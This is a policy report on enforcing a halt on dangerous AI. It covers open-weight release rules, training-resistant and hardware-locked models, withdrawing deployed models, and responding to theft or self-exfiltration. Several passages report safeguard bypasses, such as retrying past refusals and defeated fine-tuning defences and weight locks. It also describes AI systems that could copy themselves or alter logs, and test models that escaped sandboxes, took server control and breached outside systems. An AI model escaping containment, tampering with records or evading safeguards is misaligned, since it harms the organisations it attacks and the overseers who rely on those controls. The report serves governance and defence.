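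A limit on compute is more useful for controlling the student model itself. Pre-training a capable student from scratch takes far more compute than teaching it from collected answers, so a country without a suitable model would first have to do a training run that inspectors might detect. But many developers already have suitable models, and anyone can download an open-weight one. To restrain anyone with such a model, a halt would have to cover post-training as well. It could also limit how many chips they use to run the finished student.

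A closed service for a small group of safety researchers would avoid many of these problems. The holder could meet each researcher, keep every exchange for as long as the halt lasted, and have staff review unusual requests the same day. It could also show the researchers the model's full reasoning, which they need to judge whether the model is safe, because it would no longer have to hide that reasoning from thousands of unknown users.

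## Deciding whether weights may be published

A developer that runs a model as a service can close an account, repair a filter or switch the model off. Once it publishes the weights, it permanently loses these powers, and no government can restore them. The decision to publish therefore has to be right the first time, unlike other decisions about access, which can be corrected later.

### Why nobody can undo a release

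Anyone who downloads a model's weights can copy and share them, and nobody keeps a list of who has them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that monitoring, filters and bans work only while the developer controls access. The model's trained refusals remain, but anyone with the weights can often remove them easily. AISI met little resistance when it tested the hacking skills of two open-weight models in 2026. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past the refusal by retrying a few times.

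Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a July open letter signed by companies that support open release, concedes that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace. Z.ai acknowledged the same about GLM-5.3 before publishing it, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

Meta lost control of a model's weights in 2023 without choosing to publish them. In February it offered the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later somebody posted the files online as a torrent, a download that each recipient can also supply to others. Meta had some copies taken off websites, but it could not remove those on people's own computers, and hobbyists soon had the smallest version running on laptops.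 *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) cites a leak of LLaMA weights as an example of how little a signed agreement protects a model. The harm was limited because LLaMA was weak by today's standards, but a dangerous model would have spread just as fast.

Publishing a model's weights also releases any abilities that people later learn to bring out of it. According to *GLM-5.3*, the page where Z.ai offers the weights, the model more than doubled the scores of its predecessor, GLM-5.2, at exploiting security flaws, and its hacking ability grew faster than the company expected. GLM-5.2 was already public, and the two models share the same base, so all the gains came from post-training. A test of GLM-5.2 in June could not have shown what Z.ai would get out of that base by August. Another developer with enough skill and chips could have tried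 the same thing.

### How long closed models stay ahead

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap between open-weight and closed models on 3 December 2026, using an index from the company Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on one scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked up when a publicly available closed model had first scored as high. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337, a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before 3 December. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows daily until a better open-weight model appears.

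| Leading open-weight model | Developer | Leads in | Behind closed models by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | General ability | 93 days (December) |
| Ergo | Amazon (United States) | General ability among US open models | 177 days (December) |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai (China) | Hacking | 6 to 7 months (October) |

The figure for GLM-5.3 comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, also found the earlier GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

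Open models may lag closed ones by more than three months. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and puts the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, probably because developers tune their models to tests they can see. Open models are cheap to run, which partly makes up for the lag. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack on a company network cost $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model that got equally far.

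Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) translates the lag into working time. It uses data from METR, a research group that measures how long a task, in hours of human work, a model can complete half the time. For closed models this length doubles about every 5.5 months, and Mozilla puts open models 4.4 months behind. Closed models can therefore handle tasks

2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74

times as long, which is a useful lead but not a large one.

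If a government restricted the best closed models to vetted users and left open ones alone, then on these figures anyone could download a model of similar general ability after three or four months, and one of similar hacking ability after six or seven. Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days is about as long as the lag was when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro. The restriction would be effective for somewhat longer with models that companies have never released, and longer still if it cut off the answers that open developers use for distillation. It would still only delay access. AISI regards the lag as time for defenders to prepare, which is a realistic use of it, but a halt meant to last for years has to cover open releases as well.

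### Models that resist further training

Some researchers hope to make publishing weights safer by changing the model so that dangerous abilities are hard to restore or so that the weights run only on certain chips. Barnett and colleagues gave both approaches their lowest readiness grade in 2025, and later experiments have not clearly overturned that judgement.

The simplest way to resist fine-tuning is to modify a finished model, for example by training it to forget dangerous material or to break down if somebody retrains it. Such defences have worked poorly. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that two simple methods defeated them without any fine-tuning. The defences made the models safer in ordinary use but left the harmful knowledge from pre-training in place.

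Leaving dangerous documents out of the training data works better, because the model never learns what they contain. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes strict filtering as the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far. It cites experiments by O'Brien and colleagues in which undoing the filter took up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, or 305 million tokens. The paper's own tests used models trained on protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made models with 35 million to 3 billion weights worse at tasks involving viruses but no worse at others. The effect was stronger in the larger models.

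"Tamper-resistant" is a relative term here. For a model that uses 32 billion weights per token, training on 305 million tokens takes

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (305 × 10⁶) ≈ 5.9 × 10¹⁹ operations

Eight chips, each performing a thousand trillion useful operations a second, would need about two hours. Large models may need more or fewer tokens than the ones O'Brien and colleagues tested, but compute is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Finding enough of the right text is harder, so filtering probably protects best when the relevant knowledge is already scarce.

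Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, go further and suppress unwanted knowledge during pre-training. Ordinary training moves the weights in small steps that reduce the loss. Glarou and Jaggi train on filtered text in this way, but at intervals they take a step in the opposite direction on the unwanted text:

- ordinary step: new weights = old weights − *s* × (gradient of the loss on permitted text)
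- suppression step: new weights = old weights + *s* × (gradient of the loss on unwanted text)

The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and *s* sets the size of the step. The second kind of step makes the model actively bad at predicting the unwanted text.

Medical papers served as a harmless stand-in for dangerous material. A suppressed model with 1 billion weights needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text as one that was only filtered to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. Suppression somewhat worsened performance on the text the model was supposed to learn, though the trade-off improved with size. The result is promising, but Kimi K3 is 2,800 times larger than the 1-billion-weight model. The paper also dates from November 2026, so other researchers have had little time to attack the method.

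Both techniques have to start before pre-training, so they cannot help with models that already exist. A filtered model can still read a dangerous document that its user supplies. Filtering also suits some dangers better than others. A developer can leave papers on viruses out of the training data, but much of hacking is the ordinary programming skill that most customers are paying for.

### Models that run only on certain chips

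*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes three ways to bind weights to hardware. The owner can encrypt them so that only a verified chip can decrypt them, as in confidential computing. The calculation can depend on tiny physical differences between chips. Or a manufacturer can build the weights permanently into the silicon, so that there is no file to copy.

Clifford and colleagues tested cheap locks that use features of existing chips. Their "soft" locks make a model slow or inaccurate on the wrong hardware. One kept a small image classifier 93% accurate on approved hardware but cut its accuracy to about 10%, no better than guessing, on other hardware. Retraining quickly undid some of these locks, and software that imitated the approved chip ran a small language model at roughly half speed, which a thief could easily tolerate. Their "hard" locks scramble the weights with a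 key derived from the chip, which is much more difficult to reverse. Clifford and colleagues say that a knowledgeable attacker with enough effort and access could get round any of their locks.

*LLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a stronger design. In most language models, a small share of the units produce unusually large values that matter far more than the rest. The design identifies these units and adjusts the weights so that the model works only if the chip rearranges their values during the calculation, in a secret order that it stores as a key. A further transformation spreads the importance evenly across the protected units, so that an attacker can't recover most of the model's ability by guessing where only a few of the values belong.

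Li and colleagues locked four language models, each with 4 to 8 billion weights, so that they were unusable without a key. A 7,168-bit key added less than 0.1% to the computation. The researchers then attacked the lock, with access to the weights and to a working copy they could query. Their best attack put up to 86% of the protected units back in the right place when there were 256 of them, but no more than 38% when there were 8,192.

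Those attacks ran for at most two hours on a workstation with one graphics card, so they are weak evidence of what a state could do in a year. Li and colleagues also concede that an attacker with enough compute might use distillation to replace the whole locked part. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (2026) describes how an older design failed when researchers recovered key information from it without reading the key out of the chip.

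Even a perfect hardware lock would be of limited use in a halt. The design by Li and colleagues needs chips with an added component, and it locks a model only after training, so the developer still has to guard the unlocked original. The lock doesn't stop the owner of an approved chip from asking the model for dangerous help. A model that runs only on approved chips also offers few of the freedoms that make people want open weights. Hardware locks are better suited to limiting the damage from theft than to making publication safe.

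### Four possible rules for publication

The most permissive rule is to set no limit, and American federal policy is close to that. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that the White House's voluntary testing framework of August 2026 covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities, although it may later extend to an open model that makes a leap in ability. Debate in Washington has mostly been about Chinese models. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reports technical defences against distillation and bans on government purchases, but no general ban. In November, officials were considering whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Such measures influence which models businesses choose but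 do not stop a criminal from downloading one.

Under staged release, a developer gives the model to selected users first and publishes the weights later. On 14 August, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested safeguards and let chosen security partners use the model in controlled environments. Axios reports Z.ai's claim that its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, so early access can help defenders. But many organisations take longer than two weeks to install a fix. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary hold with the permanent registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their most capable hacking models. A delay works as a safety test only if the developer is prepared to cancel the release, but Z.ai had already promised a release date.

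A capability threshold makes publication depend on test results. In July, Anthropic called for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for hacking, biological and alignment risks, with an exemption for less capable models from start-ups and universities. It said the testing would have to be global and include China. Testers of an open model should also try to fine-tune it and remove its safeguards, since others will do so after release. The threshold needs a safety margin because post-training can add substantial capability within two months, as GLM-5.3 showed.

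Failing the test might lead only to a delay or extra safeguards, but a halt needs the strictest rule, a ban on publishing any model above the threshold. This is easier to enforce than most bans, since a company can't secretly publish a model it wants people to use, but it has to apply in every country with a capable developer. Regulators should also reject the compromise of allowing any model that is only slightly more capable than those already public, because each release would raise the limit for the next.

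China is working on rules that could support such a ban. In October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models and agents. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get simplified licensing. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

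The exemption is sensible, because a licence can't control a file that anyone can download, but it means the draft would do nothing about Kimi K3.1 Pro or GLM-5.3. The draft could help with a halt by requiring a licence for new releases, which would let Beijing decide whether to allow the release of weights while it can still control them. The ministry says that most AI technology will stay freely exportable, so it probably won't refuse many licences. But if China and the United States ever agreed on a threshold, China would already have a legal tool for applying it.

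### The case for openness

The July letter is the fullest recent case for open weights. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 signatories, including NVIDIA, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. They argue that open weights let universities and small businesses build on advanced models without paying frontier prices, that competition spreads the gains from AI, and that customers keep control of their data and avoid dependence on one supplier. AISI sees similar benefits, since an organisation can run an open model privately and no provider can change or withdraw it.

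Some of these uses have no commercial substitute. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori and farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava leaves on phones without a signal. Published weights also benefit research, because some safety work, including AISI's own, requires direct access to them.

A threshold based on dangerous capabilities would still allow most open models to be published, since a model that recognises cassava disease, for example, is nowhere near dangerous. Anthropic agrees that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good and says it has never advocated banning open weights as a category. Safety research on the most dangerous models is a harder case, because their weights would stay unpublished. Researchers could work inside a secure site, but the site's owner would decide who gets in and might exclude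 independent critics.

The main dispute is over whether strong open models help defenders more than attackers. The signatories say that defenders need models comparable to those their attackers use, and that more flaws are found when more people can examine a model, as with open-source software. A good example for their side is that when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, safeguards prevented leading American models from helping with the investigation, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, as saying that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic, Papadatos, replies in the same article that a hospital, unlike a ransomware gang, cannot change tactics in a week.

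The comparison with open-source software is weaker than it looks. When volunteers find a flaw in a program, its users install the corrected version. When they find that a published model helps people make weapons, its developer can publish a safer version, but people who want to make weapons will keep the old one. Closed developers can also address the problem in the Hugging Face example by giving verified defenders access with fewer restrictions, as OpenAI and Anthropic now do.

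Whether weights may be published probably depends on the danger. A software company can repair a flaw within days, so wide access to a good hacking model might eventually favour defence. Anthropic doubts that this holds for biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. This is a reason for a stricter threshold in biology than in hacking. Companies on both sides also have commercial interests. Chip makers and cloud companies earn money when customers run open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

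The strongest argument for openness is that restricting weights concentrates power. The signatories warn that a few closed providers would be single points of failure that outsiders cannot check. Banning publication above a threshold makes this problem worse, and testing does not solve it. Guaranteeing access to safe models and bringing in outside inspectors would help, though not enough for someone who distrusts the governments in charge. But publishing a dangerous model would be an odd remedy, because it would give power to everyone, including people nobody would choose to have it.

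### After a dangerous model is public

Once people have downloaded a dangerous model, a government can best limit what they do with it by controlling large amounts of compute. This can prevent large-scale AI research with the model, but not the use of a single copy.

Limits on hosting would reduce casual misuse. Few people own a server that can run the largest models, so most rely on a cloud company or an online service, which a government can forbid from offering a particular model. A government can also order sites that distribute the weights to remove them. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints. Hosting limits are less effective for smaller models. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights, about a ninth as many as Kimi K3, so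 many more people can run it on their own machines. Hosting limits also have no effect in countries that don't adopt them.

The remaining measure is to protect what the model might be used to attack. For instance, software makers often publish the code for a fix before users receive the update. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Closing that gap would help against every capable model, public or not. Governments can defend against biological weapons by having DNA suppliers screen their orders and by stockpiling protective equipment, but this takes much longer than downloading a model's weights.

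A published model, like a stolen one, stays useful during a halt, and people keep finding ways to get more out of it. Everyone in the world will therefore have access to at least the best open model from the first day throughout the halt. Developers who oppose a halt may hurry to publish before it begins, so a government should restrict new releases no later than the day it announces its plans.

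## Withdrawing models when a halt begins, and responding to a theft

Nobody can recall a model once its weights are published, but a company can withdraw a closed model from its users within hours. The closed model's weights then remain on the company's servers, on cloud platforms and in backups, and somebody has to find them and either guard or destroy them. The nearest precedent is an order the US government gave Anthropic in June 2026. It tested how fast a company can cut off users, but barely tested the work of finding the weights and guarding or destroying them.

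### The June 2026 withdrawal

On 12 June, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order applied inside and outside the United States and included the company's own foreign employees. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all its customers that night.

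| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires a licence for foreign access, and Anthropic disables both models for all customers |
| 26 June | The department drops the requirement for Mythos 5 for listed organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |

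The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, describes two conflicting accounts of how serious this was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI chief, said the technique made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the weakness or pull the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every other model the company tested, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But the milder account fits better with the government's decision to lift the controls after 18 days, once the company had added a filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases and had promised closer cooperation.

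The legal basis was an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately, without public consultation. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter. The first is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is the export regulations, which let the department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

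The department had never before treated a model itself as a controlled item. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it. A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

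Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, kept working (Fortune, 2026). The order did not require Anthropic to delete the weights, move them or stop training, and it banned access only for foreign nationals. American staff could apparently keep using both models inside the company, although Anthropic did not say in its announcements whether they did. Foreign staff regained access to Mythos 5 after two weeks, under a letter quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). The letter did not lift the restrictions on Fable 5, although the two models have the same weights. The government was controlling who used the weights and with which filters.

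Export law is therefore a poor basis for a halt. It covers transfers to foreigners, while a halt also has to stop American staff from training or running a dangerous model. The June order also applied to only one company, and Anthropic said its competitors' models could find the same flaws. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it followed no formal test or agreed threshold. The government's testing framework for new models has not settled what the test should be. The framework was still secret in October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks which models it covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments, both of which an international halt would need to settle.

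*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that Congress should give the executive a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure and court review. The *AI Kill Switch Act*, which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the US House in July 2026, comes close to this but is not law. It would require large AI companies to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access and shut a model down. After certain incidents, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so. A company that disobeyed would risk a fine of up to $20 million a day, and an appeal would not suspend the order.

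The incidents covered by the bill all involve an AI system misbehaving, for example by resisting shutdown or by causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. So a government could not use this power to begin a planned halt, or to respond when a spy steals a model that has caused no such incident. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warns that proposals for kill switches leave it dangerously unclear who may use the switches, what they turn off and when using them is justified.

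### The first days of a halt

A company that receives a halt order should first freeze copying and training, before most of its staff hear about the order. A few administrators can close the storage that holds the weights and suspend automatic backups, which would otherwise keep making copies. They should also prevent anyone from deleting logs, because investigators will need them to find older copies. The company also needs to decide quickly whether to save the weights from training jobs in progress. The newest weights exist only in the chips' memory, so stopping a job without saving them loses everything since the last checkpoint, but saving them creates another dangerous copy. If the halt is meant to prevent that model from being built, it is better to lose the work.

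The freeze should cover all further training of a dangerous model, however small. The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Those thresholds are sensible for new models, but fine-tuning can give an existing model new abilities with far fewer operations than either threshold.

The company should revoke access within the same few hours by disabling customers' accounts and API keys on its own service and asking the cloud platforms that offer the model to do the same. An AI agent running on a customer's computer then stops working at its next request to the model. Customers may not know which of their systems will fail because, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig points out, businesses build models into internal tools and systems that send requests automatically. An agent that loses its model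 halfway through a job may leave a database half moved, so the company should warn customers as soon as the freeze is in place.

Most employees should lose access at the same time as customers, but a few must keep it. Rozenshtein warns that an export control on weights could shut out researchers whom a company needs to fix the problem that worries the government. The authority and the company should agree in advance on a short list of custodians and safety researchers, chosen by role, and on any outside users who may keep access. In June it took two weeks to approve the first organisations for Mythos 5, and until then people defending critical infrastructure were locked out along with everyone else.

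Next, the company accounts for every copy, starting from the inventory it should already have. Cloud companies and customers that hold copies have to report where the files are, who can read them and which backups include them. When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it reopened its own services first and had to re-enable the model separately on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms. A withdrawal also has to reach each of those platforms. If an outside copy is encrypted and the developer controls the key, the developer can refuse to release the key again. But a machine already running the model may keep the readable weights in memory until someone shuts the machine down, so cloud staff have to confirm the shutdown.

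A company's own assurance that it has complied is not enough when it stands to lose its most valuable product. The AI Kill Switch Act would require a company to confirm that it had obeyed an order, and the government would then check through an audit, system records or an on-site inspection. The same method would suit a halt, but inspectors would also have to look for undeclared copies.

The company then moves the copies it is keeping into secure custody and destroys the others. It does this after the count because moving files temporarily creates more copies. Staff write the encrypted weights to new drives, check that the digital fingerprints match, and wipe the old drives only after the new ones have reached the vault. The danger from insiders is probably greatest during this period, when many employees know that their jobs may end and that the model will soon be impossible to get. Two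 custodians should therefore accompany each drive, and nobody should work alone with the files.

Permitted services should keep running during a halt. Under the agreement by Scher and colleagues, inspectors at the data centres would check whether the chips are running old models or training new ones. In June, Anthropic's customers could switch to Opus 4.8 the same evening. A halt authority could choose fallback models in advance and test whether hospitals, banks and power companies can work with them. The AI Kill Switch Act would have the government consider moving operations that depend on a model to a backup or an earlier version of the model.

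A fallback must not share its weights with a withdrawn model. If the authority locked away Mythos 5 but left Fable 5 open to the public, the same weights would still be on servers connected to the internet, and securing the other copies would achieve very little.

### Deleting dangerous models or keeping them

Once the copies are secure, the authority can keep or destroy them. Even a well-guarded model may be stolen or seized by a government during a long halt. Deleting every copy eliminates both risks.

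Deletion also makes the halt harder to abandon. A government that has a dangerous model in a vault can put it back into service within days if relations with a rival worsen. If the weights are gone, it has to train the model again, which takes longer and would be much easier for other countries to notice. This may be the best argument for deletion, since it applies even if the vault is perfectly secure. Deletion achieves less as training methods improve, or if the company keeps its last safe checkpoint, its training data and its code.

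The main drawback of deletion is that researchers lose the model. They may want to study why it deceived its testers, for example, or check whether a new safety method would have worked on it. If someone had already stolen a copy without being noticed, deletion would leave the thief with the only one, and defenders could no longer use their own to look for the software flaws that the thief would probably find. A company also can't prove to other countries that it kept no duplicate.

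Custody keeps these uses possible, but the files could still be stolen. It also relies on the government of the country where the vault is, which could change its mind. Several countries could each hold part of the decryption key, so that none could open the files alone. This would help against a sudden change of policy, but not if the government had secretly kept a readable copy.

Published plans mostly assume that the models will continue to exist. Barnett and colleagues do not include deleting existing models among their 35 measures, and Scher and colleagues concentrate on preventing new training. The AI Kill Switch Act would explicitly require a company that received an emergency order to preserve the model's weights and operating records. Preserving them makes sense after an accident, when investigators need the evidence, but storing them securely for decades is a different undertaking.

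In the first days of a halt, custody is better than deletion because the authority can still delete the files later. It should then set a date for deciding about each model separately. It can delete unfinished checkpoints and spare fine-tuned versions early, since they give thieves more to steal and rarely have much research value. A model that could restart AI research in a rival's data centres is a strong candidate for deletion if no safety team has a definite plan for using it. For the few models that researchers need, one copy in a vault and one at a secure research site are probably enough.

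### Responding to a theft

The holder may learn of a theft from an alarm, an informant or a stranger offering the model for sale. If data is still leaving, the holder should cut the outgoing connection immediately. Watching the intruder first to learn who it is, as security teams sometimes do, may let it take more of the model, and the holder can't undo that loss.

Investigators then have to establish what was stolen. They compare the outgoing traffic with the size of the weights, allowing for possible compression. If a terabyte model shrinks from 8 bits per weight to about 1.15, as a much smaller model did in tests by Brown and colleagues, a complete but somewhat degraded copy takes up only about 144 gigabytes. The theft may therefore have succeeded even if only a seventh of the expected data left the network. If the thief took encrypted files but not the key, the holder should encrypt its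 own copy with a new key and destroy the old key. The stolen files then stay unreadable unless someone breaks the encryption.

The holder should tell the government within hours, even if it isn't sure that the theft succeeded. Over an ordinary connection of 1 gigabit per second, a thief can send a model the size of Kimi K3 to a second location in about three and a half hours. The AI Kill Switch Act would give companies 15 days to report an incident, which is enough time to send more than a hundred copies over the same connection.

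A stolen model is easiest to trace if the thief rents computers. Cloud companies can search their storage as a holder does when taking inventory, and look for customers who suddenly load very large unexplained files onto AI chips. If someone offers the model as a service, investigators can ask it and the original the same questions and compare the answers. If investigators obtained a suspect file, a hidden mark in the weights would help show which copy leaked.

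A cloud company that finds the model can preserve a record for the police, stop the job and close the account. Websites can remove the files. The police can seize private servers if a court agrees. These measures work best in countries that take part in the halt, so the parties should agree in advance on whom to call and what evidence is enough. These measures won't work against a foreign government that runs the model in its own data centres. The remaining options are diplomatic pressure, sanctions, tighter controls on chips and, in the plan by Hendrycks and colleagues, sabotage.

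Even strict limits on chips may not stop a thief from running a stolen model. Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 NVIDIA H100 chips outside monitored sites. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 of them hold 1.28 terabytes. That is too little for Kimi K3 in its published form but four times what a model with 320 billion weights, the size of GLM-5.3, needs at 8 bits per weight. A thief could run a model of that size within this limit, though not at the scale needed for a large research programme.

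While investigators search, the government should warn the thief's most likely targets. For a model that is good at hacking, these are software makers, hospitals, banks and power companies. The holder can run its own copy inside the secure site to find flaws in important software and report them for repair. If the danger is biological, DNA suppliers and public health agencies need the warning first. A public announcement would reach more potential victims but would also tell criminals that there is a copy to look for, so private warnings should normally come first, unless the model is already openly for sale and secrecy no longer protects anyone.

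### Emergency shutdown

Barnett and colleagues separately discuss emergencies in which a model is already doing serious harm, such as an AI system acting on its own or a criminal using one for a large cyberattack. Much of what they suggest would also help after a theft.

| Measure | How it works | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Investigators find the hardware, for example from internet addresses | The model runs on many home computers or on machines that hackers have taken over |
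| Limiting spread | Cloud companies, banks and online job sites check who their customers are | A person lends the system an identity, or it breaks into machines instead of renting them |
| Last-resort shutdown | Authorities switch off data centres, or possibly parts of the power grid | Copies have spread far beyond data centres |
| Circuit breakers | Markets, power grids and supply chains have fail-safes that stop a fault from spreading | They limit the damage but leave the model running |

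If every copy is in a known data centre, the operator can simply turn off the machines. For copies that have spread to personal computers, Barnett and colleagues only suggest topics for further research, including cutting power to whole areas, disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulses, and using very widespread cyber weapons.

Neither a power cut nor an electromagnetic pulse is a realistic way to recover a stolen model. A power cut stops the copies that are running, but the files survive on the drives, so the copies can run again when the power returns. An electromagnetic pulse strong enough to destroy the computers would probably also destroy much else that people need to live. A government would also have to take these measures in every country with copies. Once a dangerous model has spread widely across consumer hardware, no means now available can shut it down completely, and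 the authority should put its effort into protecting targets and limiting large-scale compute.

Authorities have somewhat more time to contain the largest models than smaller ones, because the largest are harder to run on ordinary computers. Even compressed to 1.15 bits per weight, Kimi K3 would take up about 400 gigabytes, far more than a home graphics card can hold. Somebody could split it among many hijacked computers, but it would run slowly because the parts would have to keep exchanging data over the internet.

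An AI system might also copy its own weights to outside computers, either because it is pursuing a goal its developers did not intend or because someone has tricked it. The limits on outgoing data, the search of cloud storage and the warnings to likely targets also apply here. Identity checks may work better against an AI system than against a human thief, since a system without a legal identity needs somebody's help to open a bank account or rent a server. Barnett and colleagues therefore suggest publicity campaigns asking people not to cooperate with such a system.

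Some steps have to change if the model escapes by copying itself. The holder should immediately stop every other copy, including those that write its code or watch its network, because they may behave as the escaped copy did. It should also assume that the model could have altered any log it had permission to edit, and rely on records from separate devices. There may be no thief to arrest, and arresting an accomplice would not stop a model that can already pay for its own servers. Speed matters even more than after an ordinary theft, because a thief may need days to set up a stolen model, while a model that copies itself could start looking for its next computer as soon as the first copy runs.

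## Checking that the protection is real

A company that has to lock away a dangerous model will usually believe its own report that it has done so, but the report can still be wrong. In 2026 several leading developers thought they were testing models on networks with no connection to the internet, and some were mistaken for months. A halt therefore needs evidence that doesn't depend on the word of whoever holds the model, especially when that is a rival state.

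### Closed test environments that were open

Developers measure a new model's hacking skills by giving it a made-up target on a closed network, with the usual filters switched off. At four companies, models taking such tests got onto the internet and entered real organisations' systems.

| Developer | When | How the models got online | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | From January 2026 | An outside tester's machines had internet access by mistake | Anthropic searched its old test records in July and August |
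| Google | May | Same tester, same flaw | The developers learned of the problem in late July, and Google confirmed it in September after a press report |
| Meta | Confirmed in August | Same tester's error | A press report, which Meta confirmed |
| OpenAI | May to July | Models exploited unknown flaws in an internal server | A security alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed a break-in |

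The tester was Irregular, the AI security company. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the incidents to a misunderstanding. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but the machines were connected, and neither company knew. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, cites a person familiar with the matter who said that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Fortune (2026) reports that the same error was behind Meta's case. OpenAI's models had no open connection, but they found a way out through a server that supplied them with software.

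Anthropic did not notice its incidents as they happened, and neither did the first two victims it contacted. The company began looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and by the next day had found three incidents among 141,006 past test runs. That search missed a batch of runs, so Anthropic did not find a fourth incident, from January, until August, while gathering records for the research group METR. It then searched about 481 million records. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found nothing else as serious.

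Spot checks would probably have missed all three incidents found in July. The incidents came from only six runs, so a random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including any of those runs (1 − 0.99⁶).

OpenAI had warnings but did not understand them. According to OpenAI's technical report, in late May an internal team saw models leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet. On 27 June an alert led security staff to a test run, and the staff on call advised that it did not need to stop. On 5 July staff found that models had taken administrator control of the server. They took it offline and fixed the flaws they knew about, and OpenAI resumed hacking tests on 7 July. The models broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

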